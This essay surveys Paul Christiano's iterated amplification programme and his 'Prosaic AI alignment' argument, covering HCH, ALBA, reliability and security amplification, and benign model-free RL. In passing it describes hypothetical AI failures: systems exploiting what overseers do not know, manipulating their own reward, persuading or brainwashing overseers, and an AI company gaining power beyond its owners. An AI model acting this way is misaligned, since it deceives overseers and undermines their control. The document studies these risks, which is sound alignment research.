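An approval-directed agent can only be as wise as its overseer, so Christiano needed overseers who would improve as fast as the agents they judged. His plan was iterated amplification, in which a person supervises each new system with the help of copies of the previous one. Between January 2016 and March 2017 he broke the plan into separate problems and wrote a post on nearly every one. In most of these posts he assumed the other problems were solved and asked what would still go wrong.

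### Humans consulting HCH

In *Humans Consulting HCH*, posted on 29 January 2016 and republished in 2018, Christiano imagines giving a person named Hugh a question-answering machine. The machine answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine to help him. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Yudkowsky suggested a recursive acronym, and Christiano settled on HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH".

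Christiano wanted a precise definition of a person's "enlightened judgment", roughly what they would conclude if they could think as long and as well as they liked. He said HCH had "plenty of problems" but that he knew of nothing better.

One reader of the 2018 copy could not see how anyone in the chain would do any work, since if Hugh passes his question to the machine, the copy of him inside will do the same, and so on forever. Another reader, Vaniver, answered with the example of a mathematical proof. In his example, Hugh could prove a theorem if he had three lemmas (smaller results that the proof depends on), so he asks the machine for each one separately. The copy who receives the first lemma may split it into three smaller ones. Eventually a copy receives one easy enough to prove directly, and the proofs pass back up the chain. The process ends as long as every question is smaller than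 the one it came from.

The first reader replied that Hugh would then only get the answer he would have reached alone, but faster. Christiano could have accepted that, since an answer that would take Hugh a thousand years is worth having today. But the two answers might not match, because nobody in the tree spends long enough on the problem to understand all of it.

A commenter called cousin_it asked about a limited version with ten levels, in which each person thinks for one day and can ask ten questions. Christiano guessed that this was roughly enough to "go from no calculus to general relativity", though he said that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. Such a tree contains 1,111,111,111 working days, or about three million years of labour. The commenter pointed out that a day is not enough to become fluent in calculus, and asked what the people at each level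 would be doing. Christiano did not reply to this comment, which got the most votes in the thread.

Nobody can build HCH itself, so Christiano defined versions that might be buildable. For a prediction algorithm P, HCHᴾ is P's prediction of what a person would say after consulting HCHᴾ. For a reinforcement-learning algorithm A, which learns by trial and error to earn a high score, max-HCHᴬ is the output A produces when the score is set by a person who can consult max-HCHᴬ. In a third version, a prediction market supplies the answers. None of these can be more capable than the underlying algorithm or market. Christiano's intuition was that max-HCHᴬ could probably match its algorithm and that the other two probably could not match theirs, but he wrote, "I honestly don't know." He also saw a tension between usefulness and safety, because a more guarded Hugh, who refuses to act on answers he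 does not understand, is more likely to have the system do what he wants but will get less use out of it.

A definition that refers to itself may also have more than one solution. As cousin_it noted, HCH might return a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. A machine that always returned this answer would perfectly imitate its brainwashed user. Christiano agreed that the definition allows more than one solution if the chain of questions never ends, and he would not count on a training method "magically finding" the right one. A safer approach is to start with an ordinary person and build upwards.

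### ALBA and the training loop

Christiano described such a procedure in 2016 under the name ALBA and put an implementation on GitHub. In slides from January 2017, he explained that he wanted one because he hoped to produce an aligned version of whatever kind of AI turned out to work, and for that version to be just as good (Christiano, 2017). Otherwise, he argued, developers would have an incentive to "skimp" on alignment, unaligned systems would gain influence, and society would face a legal and political problem whose difficulty depended on how close researchers had come to matching the unaligned systems.

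The loop goes as follows:

1. Start with a person, H, who is trustworthy but slow.
2. Train a fast system, A, to do what H would rate highly. A will be less capable than H.
3. Give H many copies of A as assistants. Christiano wrote Hᴬ for the combination, which is slow but more capable than A and, with luck, more capable than H alone.
4. Train a new fast system, A⁺, on the judgments of Hᴬ.
5. Give H copies of A⁺ and continue.

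Step 3 is amplification. Steps 2 and 4 are what people later called distillation, because they compress the work of a slow process into a fast model. The loop needs amplification because each distilled system learns from a teacher it cannot quite match, so repeated distillation alone produces weaker and weaker systems. But the work needed for amplification grows quickly. If every person in the tree consulted a thousand assistants, three levels would take a billion consultations for a single answer. Distillation reduces the work per answer before the next round starts.

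Stuart Armstrong thought ALBA was good in practice but questioned whether a system could become more capable while staying aligned. He argued that "aligned" has no clear meaning until one specifies how powerful the system is. A reward might match human happiness perfectly in every circumstance people have thought of, and still fail once a stronger system brings about circumstances nobody has thought of. This is a strong objection to a reward fixed at the start. In ALBA, a stronger overseer supplies new judgments every round, which helps, but that overseer also has to be right about situations none of its predecessors faced.

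The slides identify the "key challenge" as producing the reward function, the rule that scores the system's behaviour during training. The program they show includes the line "from capabilities import RL", so it takes a powerful reinforcement-learning algorithm as given, and ALBA is meant to supply the reward function.

Even an overseer who is cleverer than the system may give it the wrong score. Suppose a publisher trains a system to write original stories, and the system copies one from an obscure book. An editor with better judgment than the system will give the story full marks if she has never come across the book. To catch the copying, she needs to know how the system produced the story. This is informed oversight, the problem of giving an overseer enough insight into how an action was chosen to judge it properly. In ALBA the problem comes up at every training step, and a system that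 learns to exploit what the overseer doesn't know will pass that behavior on when it becomes the assistant for the next round.

Christiano treated informed oversight as one of several research problems whose solutions would together make the training step work. Another was semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the overseer scores only a few of the system's actions because scoring all of them would be impractical. A third was adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make the system misbehave and train it on those. It was still unclear whether step 3 was possible at all.

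### Capability amplification

"Capability amplification", from 2 October 2016, is about how to turn one policy into a better one by using it many times. A policy is a rule for choosing actions based on what the system has observed. Christiano allowed the amplified policy up to one day and assumed the weaker policy runs in a second, so even someone asking it one question at a time could use it tens of thousands of times.

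His small example has a time limit of twenty seconds. A question-answering system cannot tell whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water, because it cannot combine the facts it has without help. A person asks it how to measure solubility, and it answers that you see how much dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. The person then asks how much of each dissolves in a litre, gets 360 grams for salt and 2 kilograms for sugar, and concludes that sugar is about six times more soluble.

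Christiano called a policy *reachable* if one can get to it through a chain in which no policy is better than the amplified version of the one before. Ideally, one could start with a policy that does nothing and reach every policy the learning algorithm can represent. An *obstruction* is a line that the chain cannot cross, because no policy below it, once amplified, is as good as any policy above it. He wanted researchers to look both for better methods of amplification and for obstructions that would defeat them.

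He supplied an artificial obstruction himself. In his example, a person's brain contains a random rule that assigns yes or no to every string of zeros and ones, and the only way to consult the rule is to read the person a string at one digit per second. If the amplification procedure lasts *N* seconds, nobody can find out the rule's answer for a string of *N* + 1 digits. Adding assistants doesn't help, because they also know the rule's answers only for strings of up to *N* digits.

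Whether this matters depends on what the rule encodes. If it is just noise, nobody needs it. If it encodes details of the person's values, Christiano thought the system could manage without them at first, much as he had argued about act-based agents. He was more worried about a rule that encodes how to make good predictions, because a system without it might lose to a competitor that had it.

A more realistic case is a textbook on general relativity, written by copies of a person who has never encountered calculus and whose memory lasts one day. No copy will ever understand the theory, so the understanding has to be spread across many copies who somehow agree on individual sentences. "This sounds like a hard problem," Christiano wrote. Two years later, he guessed in his reply to cousin_it that ten levels of people might manage almost exactly this, but he did not explain there how they would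 do it.

Christiano rated capability amplification as less tractable than his other research problems and thought it unlikely to suit machine-learning researchers, though it might suit philosophers. This surprised at least one reader, because the whole plan depends on capability amplification. Christiano allowed that the problem might be "a restatement of the original problem", in which case dividing up the work would have achieved very little. He also left open whether harmless agents stay harmless when combined, although he later told Yudkowsky, in an exchange published by MIRI, that misalignment results from "specific optimization pressures" and does not "magically" appear.

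### Why errors needed a post of their own

A large answer that depends on many small ones can go wrong in many places. In "Reliability amplification", from 20 October 2016, Christiano imagined combining ten decisions, each with a 1% chance of being bad. If a single bad decision ruins the result, the result is bad about 10% of the time.

It gets much worse with more levels. Suppose a question splits into ten subquestions, each of those splits into ten more, and each of those into ten again. Counting the original question, the tree contains 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 answers. If each answer is independently wrong 1% of the time and any error spoils the result, the chance of success is

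0.99¹¹¹¹ ≈ 0.000014,

or about 1 in 70,000. Now let three copies answer at every point in the tree and take the majority. The majority is wrong only if at least two copies are wrong, which has a probability of

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003.

The chance that all 1,111 majorities are right is then about 72%. If the three voters share the answers from the level below, the work only triples. With five voters, the chance would be about 99%.

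The problem is harder than this suggests, because real errors are not independent. Copies of one system have the same training and blind spots. Suppose each copy is wrong 1% of the time and one error in ten is shared, so that all the copies are wrong together 0.1% of the time. Three voters then succeed only about 25% of the time, and adding more voters cannot raise this above 33%.

Christiano proposed a subtler kind of vote. Three copies of the system talk for a while, each proposes an action, and they choose by approval voting, where each voter can support several options. If a copy is bad with a small probability ε, the chance of getting two bad copies is roughly 3ε², small enough to ignore. The outcome therefore depends mainly on the case with one bad copy and two good ones. If the good copies are better than chance at recognising each other's proposals, the group will be more reliable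 than its members, and repeating the procedure may help further.

He explained why this is harder than building redundancy into computers. Two working computers will give the same result for a sum, but two sensible advisers may well recommend different actions. If the copies propose 99 good answers and one bad one, and cannot agree on which good answer to choose, the bad one may still win 1% of the time. The bad copy also must not be much cleverer than the others, or it will talk them into a mistake too subtle for them to notice. Arguing also leaves the copies less time to work on the problem.

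Long projects add another complication, because each copy may have its own plan in mind. If the group votes for one copy's first move, it commits to a plan that only that copy understands. The other two cannot carry on if that copy later fails. Christiano therefore required the copies to be able to agree on a plan as well as an action.

All this costs some capability, so he gave a condition for the whole arrangement to make progress. Let one round of capability amplification raise capability by Δ′ and multiply the error rate by R′, and let one round of reliability amplification lower capability by Δ and divide the error rate by R. The two can be combined profitably if

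Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R.

Suppose amplification adds three units of capability but makes errors ten times as common. If a round of voting lowers capability by one unit and cuts errors to a tenth, each cycle gains two units with no loss of reliability. If voting only halves the errors, it takes about 3.3 rounds to return them to their original rate. Those rounds lower capability by 3.3 units, so the system ends up less capable than it started. Christiano thought the condition for a net gain was "quite plausible but definitely not a sure thing".

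He added the voting scheme to the ALBA code and reported that this had moved one issue from the "FIXME: will fail" column to "TODO: needs improvement". He also warned that if reliability amplification did not work well, cascading failures could be fatal to any attempt to build a powerful aligned agent out of weak ones.

A reader of the republished post then commented that voting helps only if failure is rare on the question at hand. Some questions might make nearly every copy fail, and voting on those makes things worse. If 90% of copies get a question wrong, a majority of three gets it wrong about 97% of the time. The reader realized, partly while writing the comment, that Christiano had set this case aside as a separate problem.

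### Security amplification and meta-execution

"Security amplification" followed on 26 October 2016. Christiano measured a system's security by how hard it is to find an input that makes the system behave badly. Human judgment is not very secure by this measure, since trickery, threats or a bug in the software that records it can make it fail. A system that learns from human judgment will tend to have the same weaknesses. Christiano wanted to make bad inputs several times harder to find at each round, so that after enough rounds nobody would find one in practice.

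His post "Meta-execution" proposes a method of the same name, in which no single agent ever sees the whole input. The agents exchange messages made of text and pointers to other messages or agents. The first agent receives the question of what the system should do, along with a pointer to the latest input. It can look at what a pointer refers to, create a new agent, ask an agent a question, or reply. For example, an agent sorting a list may see only that the list has a first element called "green" and remaining elements called "purple". It can ask other agents about green and purple without looking at either.

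Agents can produce new messages and new agents but cannot alter existing ones. Christiano preferred this because an agent that changes shared information has to know how the other agents are using it, whereas an agent that answers a question only has to give a helpful answer. The computation starts with a fixed budget, such as a billion operations, and an agent that asks a question must give part of its budget to the agent that answers. At the end, the system turns the final message into an action by asking steadily simpler questions, down to ones with a yes or no answer.

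To show how this might improve security, Christiano imagined an agent that fails whenever it encounters the phrase "not playing solitaire". In meta-execution, an agent handling a message that contains the phrase may see only that the message has a sentence with a certain list of words. Another agent may learn that the sentence denies some property of some object. The agents can also vary their wording at random, so an attacker cannot easily force one of them to produce the phrase. Instead of just saying the phrase, the attacker has to take the harder route of engineering a situation in which it becomes likely.

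Persuasive arguments are a more serious threat. A mind much cleverer than a human might be able to convince people of nearly anything. Christiano proposed examining the steps that led a person to a conclusion and asking whether they justify it. An attacker could respond with an argument that survives this inspection, an inspection of the inspection, and so on. He admitted that such an argument would be an obstruction, but he could not think of a plausible example, and he was not sure that an argument that passed every such test should count as wrong.

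Christiano said in the post that he could not argue convincingly that meta-execution would handle any of his examples, and that the largest uncertainty was whether it could work at all. He had spent a summer trying it out in a programming project called dwimmer, and came away more optimistic about its security but unsure whether it was a practical way to automate programming. He later added a note saying that meta-execution could not provide security amplification on its own. A prize-winning entry in his 2018 contest made the same criticism.

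Readers found this part of the scheme hard to follow. Christiano summarised meta-execution as annotated functional programming, a strong version of HCH, and "a level of indirection". A LessWrong user who had been trying to understand the work at a deep level could not tell what the indirection was for, and asked *what does meta execution without indirection look like*. Their best guess was that it would start from the specific question one wanted to answer, instead of the general question of what the agent should do next. Judged by adoption, security amplification and meta-execution had almost no influence. Another reader later searched LessWrong for both terms and found one passing reference in three years.

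The dependence on informed oversight also remained. Security amplification cannot protect an overseer from the system it is training, because amplification becomes practical only after distillation, and distillation requires an overseer that can already judge that system properly.

### Putting the pieces together

Christiano put the parts together in "Benign model-free RL", posted on 19 March 2017. In model-free reinforcement learning, a system learns what to do without building an explicit model of the world to plan with. Christiano called an agent "benign" if it does not work against its user. The curated sequence *Iterated Amplification* presents this post as the general outline of the scheme, into which one can insert any algorithms for amplification, reward learning and robustness. Reward learning turns the overseer's judgments into a training signal. Robustness keeps the trained agent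 benign in situations unlike those it trained on, even if it becomes incompetent there.

He then made two claims. The first is that every agent in the sequence is benign, which he argued by induction. The person at the start is benign, training on a benign overseer gives a benign agent, and amplifying a benign agent gives a benign overseer. But each step may hold only with high probability. Christiano noted that the chance of error may grow exponentially over the rounds, and that the amplification step would need a stronger guarantee to prevent this.

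The other claim is that the final agent is as capable as any that the same learning algorithm could produce. If the agents stopped improving at some lower level, amplification would produce an overseer above that level, and training would then produce an agent above it too. The argument is valid, but it assumes that capability amplification has no obstructions, meaning that it can get past any level below the maximum. Whether it can was the open question of October 2016. Christiano said that neither claim had been formalised and that perhaps neither could be completely.

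The post also contains a budget, which is helpful because a safe method that costs too much will lose to an unsafe one. He expressed the extra cost of training as

slowdown from reward learning and robustness + (overseer calls per agent call) × (cost of the overseer relative to the agent).

He said he would be happy with an overhead of 10% + 0.01% × 1,000 = 20%. At that level, an overseer that uses a thousand times as many resources as the agent can look at one action in ten thousand. Earlier in the post he had used one action in a hundred as an example, which would raise the overhead to 10% + 1% × 1,000 = 1,010%, so training would take about eleven times the usual resources. Keeping the overhead to 20% therefore requires a learner that needs very little feedback, another problem he had left to separate work.

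Training a series of agents also takes longer. If each agent takes a fifth as long to train as its successor, all the earlier ones together add only 25% to the training time of the last. Alternatively, one can train a single agent and let it advise its own overseer as it learns. Christiano expected this to be more practical, but it brings back the problem of the universal answer. An agent might manipulate the reward function so that it rewards manipulation, and the manipulation would then sustain itself. To prevent this, the overseer would sometimes have to decide without help or consult an older version of the agent.

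He put the chance that the basic strategy could eventually train benign, state-of-the-art agents of this kind at "perhaps as high as 50%", and called robustness the largest technical uncertainty. The estimate excludes systems that plan with a model of the world, which he thought were a likely sticking point. He did not consider the conceptual issues settled, but he had stopped prioritizing them and was building a practical implementation because he thought experiments would now help the work.

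### AlphaGo Zero and the 2018 experiment

The best illustration of the loop came from the AI company DeepMind. In October 2017 it published AlphaGo Zero, a program that reached superhuman strength at the board game Go without studying any human games. Christiano responded with a post, "AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification", arguing that the program worked in much the same way as his scheme.

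AlphaGo Zero has a neural network that takes a board position as input and outputs promising moves and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, the program uses the network to guide a search through about 1,600 simulated continuations, which usually finds a better move than the network's first suggestion. Training then adjusts the network to predict the move the search chose. A better network makes the search stronger, which gives the network a better target to learn from. The search is the amplification step and the training is distillation.

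AlphaGo Zero shows that such a loop can start from random play and run for a great many rounds without collapsing, which was reasonable to doubt in 2016. But its network also learns from who won each game, which the rules of Go determine. If the search makes a consistent error, the program will lose games because of it and the network will learn to correct it. In iterated amplification, the overseer's judgment is the only standard, so a mistake that Hugh and all his assistants share can survive from round to round. Searching ahead in Go is also a proven way to improve on a first guess, because the program can simulate the rules perfectly, but nobody had shown that splitting a question into subquestions improves reasoning in general. And because AlphaGo Zero had only one possible objective, its success is evidence about capability but very little evidence about whether a system would continue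 to serve its user.

In 2018, Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei tested the loop without a final score in "Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts". They used five algorithmic tasks, including finding the shortest path through a network and working out the effect of repeating the same shuffle many times. Each task breaks into easier questions. To find where a card ends up after 64 shuffles, for example, one can ask where it is after 32, and then where a card in that position will be after another 32. A simple program stood in for the human expert and showed how to split the questions. The model learned to answer hard questions from its own answers to easier ones, without seeing the correct answers to the hard ones.

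For comparison, the researchers trained models in the ordinary way, on correct answers. The amplified models learned all five tasks, at worst modestly more slowly. This is decent evidence that the training loop can work when good decompositions exist. The experiment did not test the harder assumptions, because the researchers knew in advance how to break up every task, each question had one right answer, and the learner could not gain by misleading its overseer.

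### Limits and later standing

In 2021 a newcomer who had found the essays through a guide to alignment research asked whether anyone was still pursuing iterated amplification. Christiano replied that it was still a plausible way to train superhuman systems, but that nobody had fully worked out the details and every specific version was unsatisfactory in some way.

He named two limits, one of which was what he called inaccessible information. A trained model may contain knowledge or intuitions that cannot be explained through any series of questions a person can follow. An overseer built from such questions could not use them. A rival trained without this restriction could, and would be more capable.

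The other is the size of the tree. Beth Barnes studied a related method in which two AI systems debate in front of a human judge. She had found that a debater can construct a long argument in which every step looks plausible and neither the judge nor an honest opponent can find the flaw. Christiano thought this applied to amplification too. The tree could still be arbitrarily large compared with the human overseer, but the models' capability now seemed to limit its size. He said he had discussed some of these issues before 2018 without knowing whether they would require small adjustments or fundamental changes.

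He responded with a different training method, imitative generalization, which he considered fairly continuous with the old one. He said its capabilities had essentially the same upper limit, HCH, and that it did not handle every case. Recursive reward modelling, an alternative, lets the overseer judge an action after seeing its results, so the system can use insights that nobody could have checked beforehand. The danger is that a group of weaker agents then has to restrain a stronger one whose plan may not have looked risky in advance.

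More recent work has kept some of these ideas. The training method MONA keeps the human judgment of actions but does not need the tree of copies. In 2026, Byrnes found things to like in approval-direction but was still sceptical of iterated amplification, as he always had been, because he did not think the algorithms would work very well. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded in 2021, lists "something to align to" among the ingredients for an aligned system. This is a mathematically well-defined function that scores a model's outputs, and it can be slow and impractical. HCH is a natural candidate, since Christiano originally proposed it as a precise definition that nobody could run.

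Using AI systems to help people supervise stronger ones has become more important as laboratories plan to hand over alignment research itself to AI agents. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that this could produce convincing but badly mistaken safety assessments even if no agent tries to sabotage the work. Much of the research consists of tasks without clear criteria for success, on which human judgment is systematically flawed, so errors will go unnoticed. People may also draw overconfident conclusions from individually correct pieces of work. The argument is theoretical and concerns a broader plan than Christiano's, but his scheme has the same weakness. In the tree of 1,111 answers, a systematic flaw in human judgment would be a shared error that extra voters cannot remove.

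## "Prosaic AI alignment" (2016), and how often the posts state objections and probabilities

In the amplification posts, Christiano assumed a powerful learning algorithm and asked how to make what it produces trustworthy. He defended that starting point in "Prosaic AI alignment", published on 19 November 2016. The essay is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. Christiano called AGI "prosaic" if its builders use known methods and learn nothing fundamentally new about how intelligence works. He thought this case should probably be the largest focus of alignment research, which put him at odds with MIRI's programme of solving the basic theory first.

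### The argument, step by step

Christiano's argument needed only a modest probability that someone will build prosaic AGI, and he put the chance at more than 10%. He knew of no convincing argument against the possibility. Over the previous thirty years, learning algorithms with plenty of data and computation had done surprisingly well against approaches that require understanding "how to think". He also guessed that someone in 1990, if forced to write down how an AGI might work, could easily have put 10–20% on the methods Christiano had in mind in 2016.

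The guess about 1990 is weak evidence, because it is easy to assume that an imaginary forecaster knew things we have learned since. But 10% is a modest estimate, and to reject it a reader has to be at least 90% sure that nobody will ever reach AGI with known methods. Later progress supports Christiano's view, since today's strongest AI systems are scaled-up neural networks, though one can argue about whether the network designs invented since then count as qualitatively new ideas.

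He then argued that nobody would know how to align such a system. He expected its makers to train it by reinforcement learning, which needs a score that a computer can calculate. Profit is fairly easy to calculate, so he imagined a company run entirely by software that learns to maximise profit. The company might start by making cheaper widgets, and a more capable version might also influence government policy or extort its rivals. Its shareholders benefit as long as they control its hardware and reward signal, and everyone else probably benefits as long as the law can govern it. Christiano expected such companies to eventually become much more powerful than their owners or the police, and wrote, "I feel pessimistic about human prospects in such a world."

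One reader of the republished essay objected that a trained system does not necessarily want reward. The reader argued that rewards change how the system thinks, so well-chosen rewards might produce a mind that carries out human wishes. Christiano agreed that a system can earn high rewards in training without trying to get them. But he did not think anyone knew how to choose rewards that would do this, and he invited people to propose some and show that they worked.

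People might instead agree to hold these systems back. Christiano worried that anyone who broke the agreement would gain an economic advantage, and that even a few defectors might rapidly overtake the honest majority. He thought humanity could probably handle this, but saw "a significant risk of trouble". He considered that risk too high because he saw few other ways in which humanity could permanently damage itself.

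Why not wait until AGI is closer? Christiano's answer was that existing alignment proposals hardly depend on the things researchers would learn while building it, such as which network design or training trick works best. Having the finished system might let them work several times more efficiently, but it would not turn a problem they had no idea how to approach into one they understood. He also gave a bound for the extreme case, in which every possible design needs a completely different approach to alignment. If the most likely design has probability *p*, knowing the right design in advance speeds up the work by at most a factor of

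1 / *p*.

With four equally likely designs, *p* is 25% and the speedup is at most fourfold.

A reader asked whether the formula should use the *least* likely design. Suppose researchers divide their effort in proportion to the probabilities, and the right design is one they gave 5%. Only a twentieth of their work would be useful, so knowing the right design in advance would have made them twenty times as effective. Christiano replied that he meant the expected value of the first unit of effort, spent on the most likely design. He conceded that in an unlucky case the work might achieve far less. The bound is a decent argument for starting early, but not a guide to how a whole field should divide its effort. If everyone worked on the same one of four equally likely designs, they would pick the wrong one three times out of four, so, as the reader pointed out, a group would want to cover several.

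The last part of the argument is for people who doubt that AGI will be prosaic. Christiano thought that any AGI would probably use many of the same techniques, so the work would still apply. He also thought that alignment research mattered more if AI came soon, and that AI was much more likely to be prosaic in that case. He guessed, "just based on simple heuristics", that an hour of work was perhaps ten times as important if AI arrived within 15 years as if it arrived later.

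The factor of ten has a large effect on the conclusion. Suppose, as a simplification, that prosaic AGI has a 10% chance and would arrive within 15 years, that every other kind would come later, and that work on each is equally productive. Prosaic AGI then gets a weight of 0.1 × 10 = 1 and everything else together gets 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so prosaic AGI deserves slightly more than half of the effort. With a factor of three, the weights are 0.3 and 0.9, and its share falls to a quarter. It could still be the largest single focus if there are many alternatives, but a reader who accepts the 10% can reasonably disagree about how much other work to drop.

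It is harder to test whether the work would carry over. If AGI requires a new idea, that idea might change exactly the part of the system that makes alignment hard. MIRI's researchers could claim that their own work carries over too, since a theory of goals and reasoning that holds for any intelligent system would apply to a prosaic one.

Christiano wanted an approach to alignment that would work whatever the unknown details turned out to be. In *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment*, he turned this into three requirements:

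- **Secure:** it works acceptably even when an adversary influences the system's environment.
- **Competitive:** it costs little compared with building an unaligned system. More precisely, the share of resources spent on alignment should fall towards zero as AI systems become more powerful.
- **Scalable:** it keeps working as the underlying learning algorithms improve.

He was so strict mainly because people can easily look at an uncertain future, decide that a solution will probably be fine, and turn out to be too optimistic. It is much easier to tell whether a scheme is competitive than to estimate how badly an uncompetitive one will do. He wrote that he would rather people push back on the strong versions of these requirements than quietly accept milder ones.

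### Readers who thought it could not be done

In "Prosaic AI alignment", Christiano acknowledged that some researchers, especially at MIRI, thought aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible. They believed people would most likely need a much deeper understanding of intelligence to build an aligned system, and would be in serious trouble if AGI came before they had it.

He replied that nobody should be confident of this, because proving a problem unsolvable means ruling out every possible solution, including those nobody has thought of yet. He compared the claim to saying that a computer system cannot be compromised, and said that no existing argument for infeasibility was nearly rigorous enough to be compelling.

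This works against someone who says that aligning prosaic AGI is impossible. It is less effective against someone who says that researchers will not manage it in time, because that person only has to judge how hard the problem looks, how many people are working on it and how long they have. The comparison with computer security also helps his opponents, because anyone who claims that an alignment scheme is safe has to rule out every way it could fail, which is no easier.

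Christiano added that if the problem was infeasible, people urgently needed to know. They could not expect to catch up on alignment quickly after building prosaic AGI, so they would have to rely on coordination to prevent a catastrophe. He thought AI researchers would probably need very strong evidence of infeasibility before they seriously moved towards a different way of building AI. Research on the problem would therefore be useful even if it failed.

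These replies are in some tension. If impossibility is so hard to establish, years of failed attempts will not establish it, and a developer can always say that the next idea might work. Christiano's answer was to look for a specific obstacle, which would be much better evidence than a general impression that the problem is hopeless. In a later comment exchange, he expected researchers to find either a general way of making a design aligned, or a hard-to-align design and an argument for why nobody could align it. He said that one example from that discussion, optimising over human translations, "could well be an insurmountable obstruction" to his most ambitious goal.

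He was not entirely even-handed, though. *Directions and desiderata* lists a few ways to make a trained system reliable in unfamiliar situations. One of them, which he identified as MIRI's approach, was to understand a model's structure well enough to be confident that it would generalise correctly. He thought that finding such a solution that met his three requirements was "almost (but not completely) hopeless". With the words in brackets, this is just barely consistent with his own advice about impossibility claims.

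### Did his view of deep learning change?

Less than two years before "Prosaic AI alignment", Christiano sounded much more doubtful about its premise. In *Recent AI safety work*, which LessWrong (2014) lists under his username with the date 30 December 2014, he referred to the "(highly improbable) assumption that various deep learning architectures could yield human-level performance".

He made the remark while listing research he was excited about, and he thought there was a good chance of finding a plausibly safe design for some of these architectures. So he was already keen to study this case, even though he did not expect it to happen at the time.

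The two statements are also about slightly different things. In 2014 he was discussing particular kinds of neural network, perhaps only those known at the time. The 2016 definition is broader and covers any AGI that needs no qualitatively new ideas. The change in his estimate may also have been small, since "highly improbable" could mean 5% and "more than 10%" is only a minimum.

Still, his view very probably changed. He went from calling the assumption highly improbable to seeing "a reasonable chance" of prosaic AGI and giving it priority over everything else. His other work shifted in the same direction. By 2016 he had withdrawn his claim that black-box search probably could not produce approval-directed agents. He had also returned to the steering problem, the problem of turning a given machine ability into a program as useful as a well-motivated person with that ability. In 2014 he had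 thought that reinforcement learners would be the hardest starting point. In *The state of the steering problem*, posted by February 2016, he reported a "superficially plausible solution" for them, with "little idea whether it would really work".

In "Prosaic AI alignment", Christiano did not mention the 2014 remark or explain what had changed. The thirty-year record of learning algorithms can't be the whole explanation, since nearly all of it predates 2014. A computer beat a Go champion between the two posts, which may have contributed, but he did not cite it.

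### Counting objections, numbers and corrections

People sometimes describe Christiano's posts as full of explicit probabilities, and someone who started with "Prosaic AI alignment" might well agree. To check this, we counted the explicit probabilities in a fixed sample of twelve posts. Nine are from the *Iterated Amplification* sequence, and the other three are "Act based agents", "Against mimicry" and "The easy goal inference problem is still hard".

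A post counts as having objections if Christiano raises a difficulty for the proposal under discussion and either responds to it or works out its consequences. A numerical probability must express how likely he thought something was, so percentages in made-up examples do not count. Verbal confidence means phrases such as "I suspect" or "much more likely". A later correction is a note added to the post that withdraws or replaces something in it. Comments underneath the post do not count.

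| Post | Objections | Numerical probability | Verbal confidence | Later correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Act based agents" | Yes | No | Yes: "may be a realistic goal" | No |
| *Against mimicry* | Yes | No | Yes: "I suspect" | No |
| *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* | Yes | No | Yes: "much more likely" | No |
| "Prosaic AI alignment" | Yes | Yes: ">10%" | Yes: "a reasonable chance" | No |
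| *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment* | Yes | No | Yes: "almost (but not completely) hopeless" | Yes |
| "Clarifying 'AI alignment'" | Borderline | No | Yes: "I expect" | No |

The table leaves out six posts because their full text was not available for the count: "The steering problem", "Approval-directed agents", "Approval-directed bootstrapping", "Humans consulting HCH", "Security amplification" and "Techniques for optimizing worst-case performance". The closing lines of "Directions and desiderata" were also missing. Some answers for the omitted posts are clear from the essays' history. For example, "Approval-directed agents" has objections, confidence expressed in words and later corrections, but confirming that a post contains no numbers requires reading all of it.

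Only one of the six posts in the table gives a numerical probability, while all six give verbal ones. Even if every omitted post contained a number, five of the twelve would still have none, unless one appears in those closing lines. The description is therefore wrong, at least for this sample. It would be fairer to say that the posts contain many objections and verbal hedges.

The sample of twelve posts is small compared with the 41 on Christiano's Arbital list, and it is not random. He chose nine of the twelve for republication himself, so they may be more careful than the rest. He also gave numbers outside the sample, such as the estimate of up to 50% in "Benign model-free RL". That figure and the one in "Prosaic AI alignment" both bear on whether a whole line of research is worth pursuing. He mostly used words rather than numbers when he discussed whether a particular technique would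 work.

*Against mimicry* shows why a count of percent signs would mislead. In it, Christiano considered a "copycat", an AI system that predicts what its user would do and does the same, and he answered several objections before presenting one that he thought serious. Suppose a person stacking blocks succeeds 95% of the time, in about 3 seconds, and otherwise knocks the pile over. A robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks but can fail exactly as the person does. Always failing matches the person's behaviour 5% of the time, while stacking slowly never matches it, so by this standard the robot imitates the person best by failing every time. The 95% is part of the example and does not measure Christiano's confidence in his conclusion.

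The same problem arises under another common measure of imitation, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two probability distributions. If the robot always fails, its divergence from the person's behaviour is

ln(1 / 0.05) ≈ 3.0.

If the robot ever stacks the blocks slowly, the divergence is infinite, because the person has zero probability of doing so. Christiano concluded that a copycat cannot really guarantee that it "never does anything you wouldn't do", and that its user should not want such a guarantee.

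*The easy goal inference problem is still hard* makes the case for an approach before criticising it. In this approach, an AI system watches what people do, infers what they want, and helps them get it. Christiano called this "a particularly promising angle", because researchers could build such systems immediately and would see whether their ability to control AI was falling behind. He then made the task as easy as he could, asking whether researchers with unlimited computing power and a table of everything a person would do after any series of observations could work out even roughly what that person wants.

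Christiano thought that question was still wide open. A perfect model of a person will do exactly what the person does, mistakes included. To do better, the system has to identify which behaviour is a mistake, and accurate prediction alone doesn't reveal that. He guessed that the most likely principled answer to what the human brain is optimising was something like "reproductive success", which nobody wants the system to pursue. This is a good way to argue against a proposal because the objection doesn't depend on the limits of present-day computers.

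The one correction in the table replaced part of the list of reliability methods in *Directions and desiderata*. Christiano originally included ensembling, in which several models must agree before anyone trusts an answer. In a note added later, he directed readers to a newer list, where he had removed ensembling and added interpretability (understanding how a model works inside) and verification (proving that it meets a specification). He did not explain the removal in the note. He mentioned that he still considered MIRI's approach a long shot.

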